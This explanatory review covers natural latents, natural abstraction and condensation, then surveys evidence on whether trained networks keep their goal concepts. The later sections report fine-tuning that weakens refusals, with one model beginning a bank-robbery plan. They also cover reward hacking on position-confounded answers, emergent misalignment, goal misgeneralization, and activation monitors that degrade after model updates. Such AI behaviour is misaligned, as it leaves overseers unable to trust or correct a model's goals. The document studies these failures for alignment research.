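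Several readers replied that this is how a sensible agent should behave. One compared it to a short paper whose decisive experiment changes how researchers think about the brain. That seems right for beliefs, but if we want an agent's goal to last, it is still a problem that a small amount of evidence could remove the concept on which the goal depends. The same reader suggested that a realistic agent would keep two models of the line, each with its own latent, and assign a probability to each. This is more helpful, because the agent would still have the concept of the message while it doubted that the line worked.

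The post also proposes a repair, in which the agent builds its latent by *resampling*, drawing a new random copy of each part from its probabilities given the other parts. The two agents' latents still differ by about a million bits, but what they imply about the messages differs by only about 100 bits on average. A later addition to the post proves a general bound of this kind, which grows with the number of parts and so is most useful when there are few. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* takes another approach. If a latent remains natural when the probabilities of the competing hypotheses change, it is natural under each hypothesis separately. An agent could look for concepts that pass this stricter test.

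### Corrections to the approximate theory

The theory has a looser, *stochastic* version, in which a latent may include irrelevant randomness, such as an unrelated coin flip alongside the temperature of a gas. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell mistakenly claimed that resampling a latent from one of the parts would make its redundancy error at most nine times as large. They used this to argue that whenever an approximate stochastic latent exists, there is also an approximate latent without the randomness.

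Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then showed that the proof was wrong. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* proves a similar result for a different measure of error, with each new error at most five times the sum of the old ones. Lorell was not sure whether the rest of the theory should adopt that measure. In 2026, AI models found a computer-checked proof of the larger claim under the original measure. That proof allows the total error to grow by a factor of up to 1,771, a limit that further work soon reduced to 96.

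This affects how widely the translation theorem applies, but not the theorem itself, which concerns only latents without added randomness. If an approximate stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, a factor of 96 guarantees a latent of that kind with an error of at most about 0.1 bits. With a factor of 1,771, the bound is about 1.8 bits, which would be useless for a concept with only two possible values.

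### Are the things people value natural latents?

The theorem establishes what follows if a concept is natural, but not which concepts are natural. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is a broader claim about the world. *Natural Abstraction*, an overview page, states it in three parts: most systems affect distant things only through a small amount of information, that information corresponds to the concepts people normally use, and many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same concepts.

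Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect such agreement. A natural latent contains the least information that still explains how the parts are related, so it suits a mind that can pass on only a little information. It also contains the most information that can be learned from each part separately, so it suits a mind that can't rely on any one observation.

Their examples are mostly simple, such as gases, coins and dice. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes discussions of the theory for seldom mentioning friendship, loyalty or goodness, although these are what people worry about when they ask whether an AI will share human values. It proposes working through a fixed list of concepts, much as programmers run the same tests on each version of a program. The list includes balls in general and one particular ball, oranges, an enclosed gas, dogs in general and one particular dog,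 monogamy, and consciousness. The post does not yet work through any of them.

Readers suggested harder cases. One reader doubted that "chair" is natural, because stools, rocking chairs and airplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. Whether it is natural may depend on the choice of parts. The left and right halves of a stool might not show that it is a chair, but records of how people used it on Monday and on Tuesday probably would.

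Another reader proposed honesty. An ant trap deceives ants, but few people would call the person who set it dishonest, perhaps because people don't regard ants as creatures they communicate with. The reader worried that a much more intelligent AI might see people the same way. In that case the AI could have our concept of honesty and still not apply it to us.

Consent is a difficult case because the evidence for it can be misleading. A patient who was afraid to refuse might still sign the form and turn up for the operation. Neither act shows whether the agreement was free, so consent isn't redundant over these two pieces of evidence. Other evidence, such as what the patient tells a friend, might reveal it, but redundancy requires two separate sources of this kind, and they aren't guaranteed to exist.

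Welfare raises another problem, because it may combine things that have little to do with each other. Suppose that it is the sum of health and friendship, which are independent and each equally likely to be 0 or 1. A medical record reveals health, and a diary reveals friendship. Someone who reads only one of them still has 1 bit of uncertainty about welfare, so the theorem allows an uncertainty of up to 2 bits. That limit doesn't help, because the uncertainty was only 1.5 bits before the person read anything.

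However, the agent could translate health and friendship separately and then add them, as with the diamond in different stones. For example, health might be redundant over a blood test and a doctor's examination. The valued thing doesn't have to be natural, as long as it is made of natural pieces and the agent keeps the formula for combining them.

The theorem doesn't require the new model to belong to a similar mind. This bears on an objection from a reader of *The Plan*, who argued that love, humor and probably consciousness may be natural for people but less so for AIs, because they depend on how a mind is built. A program that predicts what people laugh at, both at home and at the theater, may need something like the concept of humor to explain why the two are related, even if it finds nothing funny. Whether that concept would match ours closely enough to serve as a goal is an open question.

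Wentworth's plan also lists several remaining gaps in the theory. The theory specifies what information a model has to pass from one part of the world to another, but much less about what form that information takes or what laws relate the high-level variables. An auditor could therefore know that a new model determines the temperature without knowing where in the model to find it.

### Condensation

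Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* starts with a set of questions rather than parts of the world. *Condensation*, a review of the theory, illustrates it with an information desk where clerks keep their answers in notebooks, each labeled with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, a clerk fetches every notebook labeled with at least one of them. The aim is to fetch as few pages as possible.

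Suppose answering questions about fluids takes 100 pages of their own, answering questions about animal populations takes 80, and both also require the same 50 pages on differential equations.

| Arrangement | Pages for fluids | Pages for populations | Pages for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large notebook | 230 | 230 | 230 |
| One notebook per subject, equations copied into both | 150 | 130 | 280 |
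| A separate notebook for the equations | 150 | 130 | 230 |

The third arrangement is at least as good as the others for every visitor. Ordinary compression counts only total length, so it would not favor the third arrangement over the first. In the mathematical version, notebooks correspond to latent variables and pages to bits. A condensation is perfect if it uses the fewest possible bits for every combination of questions. Eisenstat proves that two nearly perfect condensations of the same data have approximately equivalent latent variables, so agents that organize their knowledge well can translate between their concepts.

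For the two batches of coin flips, a condensation would have one notebook for the bias and a separate one for each batch's remaining details. A natural latent covers only the bias. Condensation also includes details that concern a single question, and these could matter for a goal. In the row of spins, the lamps that affected nothing else can't be natural latents over different parts of the row, but a condensation would include them if someone had asked about them.

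Two agents are guaranteed to reach similar concepts only if they organize answers to the same questions. If people ask whether a patient agreed freely and an AI needs to know only whether the patient signed, the theorem gives no reason to expect the AI to have a concept of consent. Condensation also depends on the data, because some data can't be organized so that every combination of questions can be answered with the minimum amount of information.

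### Keeping a concept without keeping the goal

Someone who has stopped believing in astrology can still work out a friend's star sign. The date on either a birth certificate or a passport determines it, and so will any model that explains why the two documents give the same date. The concept has survived the change of beliefs intact, but the person no longer uses it to make plans.

The theorem guarantees the same kind of translation. If g is the function that recovers the old concept R from the new latent M, then a utility function U(R) can be rewritten as U(g(M)). The proof does not show that an agent will adopt this new function. The diamond maximizer could use its nuclear model to identify every diamond on Earth and still value them all at zero, because its utility function still counts type-6 objects.

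Wentworth's plan treats this as a separate step. Researchers would first learn to find concepts inside an AI, then choose one that makes a good goal, and finally redirect the AI's search for plans toward it. Some readers doubt the last step is possible. One argues that a mind's values are probably spread through its habits, principles and interests, with no single place to write in a new goal.

Another reader replied that people can plan for goals they don't have. When asked how to win an election they don't care about, they reason about as well as they would for themselves, so the ability to plan seems largely separate from any particular goal. The first reader accepted this for short periods but not long ones. A person altered to work on one mathematics problem during 50 years alone on an island would sooner or later ask why they were working on it. Removing the tendency to ask such questions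 might also remove the ability to solve the problem, since a mathematician has to keep asking which questions are worth pursuing.

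## Do trained AI systems keep their goal concepts when their representations change?

If an agent built on a neural network has concepts such as harm or honesty, they are patterns in its *representation*, the internal activity that an input produces. The agent has no written utility function that a designer could look up and translate. Its representation changes when developers train the network further or replace it with a larger one. Experiments can show whether different networks form similar concepts, whether a concept stays in place while a network changes, and whether it still guides what the network does. A positive result on one of these does not imply a positive result on the others.

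### Do different networks form similar concepts?

The theory of natural latents gives conditions under which two models must share a concept, but it doesn't show how often trained networks meet them. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one is trained on images and another on text. Part of their evidence came from 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, the researchers listed the ten other pictures that produced the most similar activity in a vision network. They did the same for its caption in a language model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap was larger for more capable language models.

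Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with larger collections. For one pair of networks, the overlap was 13.5 percent among 1,024 pictures and 0.8 percent among 15 million. In a small collection, the closest match to a picture of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, the vision network finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When the researchers compared the nearest 1 percent of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, the overlap stayed stable. They conclude that the networks share broad categories but organize the details differently.

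Another measure, *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs and gives a score from 0 to 1. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger networks score higher partly by chance, because they have more dimensions and more layers to compare. Researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers, which inflates the score much as the optimizer's curse inflates the best of many estimates. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions and counted only similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced. With this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability across 204 pairs of networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the overlap between neighbors stayed near 0.85.

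Researchers still disagree about whether the similarity extends beyond close neighbors. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, linked all the inputs in each network by the shortest possible set of connections. In more capable networks, the connections increasingly joined the same pairs of inputs, but their lengths matched much less. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that about 88 percent of the shared connections join an input to its nearest neighbor, so this test mostly repeats the earlier one. They also found that correcting for chance after choosing the best layers can overcorrect. In one family of language models, this correction turned a positive trend with model size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). The trend stayed positive when they compared fixed layers, so they consider the question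 open.

Language models also differ more in how they produce answers than in how they process questions. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to 16 models. The average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 in the layers before a model's answer formed and 0.274 in the layers after. But they also found that untrained networks with random weights were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so a high score need not reflect anything the networks have learned.

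None of these measures tests a particular concept, let alone a goal. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similarity alone doesn't settle what a representation is about, just as it didn't settle which position of the plunger meant the valve was open. The results from the largest collections are also discouraging for concepts that depend on fine distinctions. Two networks might both group medical agreements together but differ on which patients consented freely.

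### Does a concept stay in place through further training?

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a concept from a network's activity. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained probes on eight chat models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They then *fine-tuned* the models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) using harmless material such as general instructions, programming tasks and arithmetic problems. Such training can still weaken a model's refusals. In 84 of the 138 resulting models, the share of harmful requests that the model carried out rose by at least 10 percentage points.

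The researchers applied the old probes, unchanged, to the new models. They read each model at the end of the user's request and again a few formatting markers later, just before the answer begins. As a control, they did the same with a probe that tells long requests from short ones. The table gives the median share of the original separation that the old probes still found.

| What the old probe reads | Where | Refusals kept | Refusals weakened |
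|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or harmless | End of request | 101% | 103% |
| Harmful or harmless | Just before answer | 87% | 38% |
| Long or short | End of request | 99% | 99% |
| Long or short | Just before answer | 72% | 58% |

At the end of the request, the harmfulness probes worked as well as before in every model, including one that complied with 92 percent of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the representations of harmful requests had moved closer to those of harmless ones. For example, one model originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. That request scored 1.02 just before the answer, on a scale where the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1. After training on general instructions, the request scored 0.52 and the model began to write a plan. After training on arithmetic, it scored 1.01 and the model still refused.

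The control shows that fine-tuning generally disturbs the point just before the answer, but the harmfulness reading tracked the refusals much more closely than the length reading did. In models with weakened refusals, new probes trained on the fine-tuned models recovered 67 percent of the original separation at that point, so the distinction had partly moved and partly shrunk. The nearly perfect readings at the end of the request depend partly on the choice of examples. For requests from unfamiliar sources, the old probes kept 84 percent of their separation at the end of the request in the models with weakened refusals, and 46 percent just before the answer. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the drift causes the weaker refusals.

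Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, reports more frequent losses in two smaller models. Duan measured probes by their AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Rounding the model's weights to save memory lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in only 2 percent of cases, but fine-tuning a small set of added weights did so in 43 percent. Across all the updates, drops of this size affected 57 percent of the probes for private information, 36 percent of those for harmfulness and 8 percent of those for refusal. Duan read the models at the end of the formatted prompt, where Cao and colleagues found the drift, and this may partly explain why losses were more frequent.

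Duan retrained the probes on the updated models and recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the distinctions had mostly moved rather than disappeared. Duan also repaired probes without labeled examples by aligning the new activity with the old, which fixed all 111 cases that needed repair. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a more extreme decline, with probes falling to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training. A simple map between the old and new activity restored them in all nine cases. The researchers could fit this map because they could run the same inputs through both versions of the network.

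Relations between a model's representations of different inputs may be more stable than the representations themselves. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), ordinary probes on one model lost roughly 8 to 10 points of AUC (out of 100) after refusal training. Probes that described each input by its similarity to a set of reference inputs lost fewer than 5 points on average.

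Other kinds of training have produced smaller changes:

- *Distillation* trains one model to imitate another. According to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), it turned the direction that marks unsafe requests by 30 to 35 degrees in four models, but the old probes kept 88 to 98 percent of their effectiveness. Other directions turned about as far.
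- *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) compares successive versions of the model OLMo. A direction that controls refusal was present after the first stage of instruction training and changed little in the later stages.
- In *Capsule Lens* (2026), 200 steps of reinforcement learning turned the directions for ordinary words such as "breakfast" and "police" by only about 11 to 15 degrees.

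The evidence about honesty is harder to interpret. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), researchers fine-tuned five models to give wrong answers. New probes on the fine-tuned models separated honest from dishonest conditions better than probes on the original models, with AUC gains of 0.16 to 0.28. But the new probes may have detected traces of the fine-tuning, so their success doesn't show that the original concept of honesty survived.

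Researchers can also test whether a *steering direction*, a pattern added to a network's activity to change its behavior, still works. For example, a refusal direction can make a model refuse more often. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), researchers added an original model's refusal direction to a version fine-tuned on medical data, at the layer where refusal was now located. One automated attack then succeeded about an eighth as often. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) reports that a refusal direction mapped between models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters worked as well as one found in the receiving model, but the plotted averages used only 15 samples.

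Replacing a model with one from another family seems to affect steering more than probing. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used neutral text to fit maps between three models from different families. Transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81 to 91 percent of their above-chance performance. Steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria the researchers had set beforehand.

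### Does the concept still guide behavior?

A probe can find a concept in a network's activity even if the network doesn't use it. The best direction for reading a concept can also differ from the best one for changing it, which is called steering. Suppose one part of the activity carries a signal for honesty plus noise, and another part carries only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second part from the first to cancel the noise. But changing the second part doesn't affect honesty, so a direction that includes it is a poor choice for steering. Sadeghi and Becker found this kind of difference in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. The best steering directions were closer to the difference between the average activity with the concept and without it.

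Steering can also change more than the intended concept. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined *features*, which are patterns of activity that interpretability tools extract from a network, using concepts such as sentiment and tense. Each feature typically responded to only one concept, but steering a feature often affected many. So if a developer strengthens an "honesty" feature and the model becomes more truthful, its other goals may have changed too.

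A more direct test is to remove the information that a probe reads. Usama and Chang trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a problem correctly. On other models, the probes were 66 percent accurate, compared with 63 percent for always guessing the more common result. Removing the information the probes read changed only 1.5 to 5.5 percent of the models' answers. The models may have held the same information in another form, so this doesn't rule out that they used it.

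Behavior in new situations gives evidence that probes can't. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts how Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated *goal misgeneralization* in 2022, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. In the standard example, an agent learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran competently to the end. Going to the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward throughout training, so training had not favored either goal. The agent may never have had the goal of getting the coin, so the example doesn't show an agent losing its goal.

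Language models can fail in the same way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), researchers trained models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. Every training label was right, but the models learned to choose answers by position instead of correctness, and the habit carried over to other kinds of questions. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a related effect, *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, makes a model behave badly on many others.

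One remedy is to include training situations that distinguish the intended goal from its substitutes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this by favoring levels with high *regret*, where the agent gets much less reward than it could. An agent that always runs to the end has high regret when the coin is elsewhere, so training concentrates on those levels. This works only if the program that generates the levels can produce them.

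Developers have also begun to explain their models' values in more detail. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that replaces a list of separate principles with reasons for acting in certain ways, though it keeps some firm rules. OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026, saying that more capable models need judgment in cases their instructions don't cover. Reasons can cover cases that a rule does not. If the diamond maximizer's designers had explained that they wanted diamonds for drilling, for example, it would have been clearer that carbon-14 was acceptable. But if every training case fits both the rule and its reason, good behavior in training can't show which one the model learned to follow.

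### Testing a goal across levels of detail

None of the studies cited here tests whether a goal survives a deliberate change in the level of abstraction. They change a network's weights, its size or the situations it faces, but not how finely it describes the situation. Researchers could test this by training an email agent on individual emails to delete clutter but never a legal notice, then switching it to software that shows and deletes only whole conversations. They would know the correct goal at the new level in advance, since the agent should never delete a conversation that contains a legal notice.

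Some of the software's descriptions of the conversations could mention the legal notice in familiar words, others could use a term absent from the training, such as "letter before action", and the rest could leave the notice out. When the notice is left out, the agent should open the conversation or ask the user before deleting anything. Some notices should also come from unusual senders, such as a landlord, in case the agent has only learned to protect emails from law firms.

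At both levels, the researchers would record what the agent deletes and whether a probe trained on single emails still detects legal notices. They would also remove the direction the probe uses and check whether the agent starts deleting legal notices while its other choices stay the same. If the probe still works but the agent deletes the notices, the concept has survived but no longer influences the agent's behavior.

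A comparison group would see single emails reworded as heavily as the conversation summaries, to separate the effect of a coarser description from that of unfamiliar wording. If the agent needs further training to use the new software, another copy should get the same amount of training on single emails. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar control, comparing models trained on harmful advice with a copy trained only on correct advice, because fine-tuning can change behavior whatever the examples contain. The researchers would then return the agent to single emails. If it protected legal notices again, the coarse description had only hidden the goal; otherwise, the switch had changed the agent.
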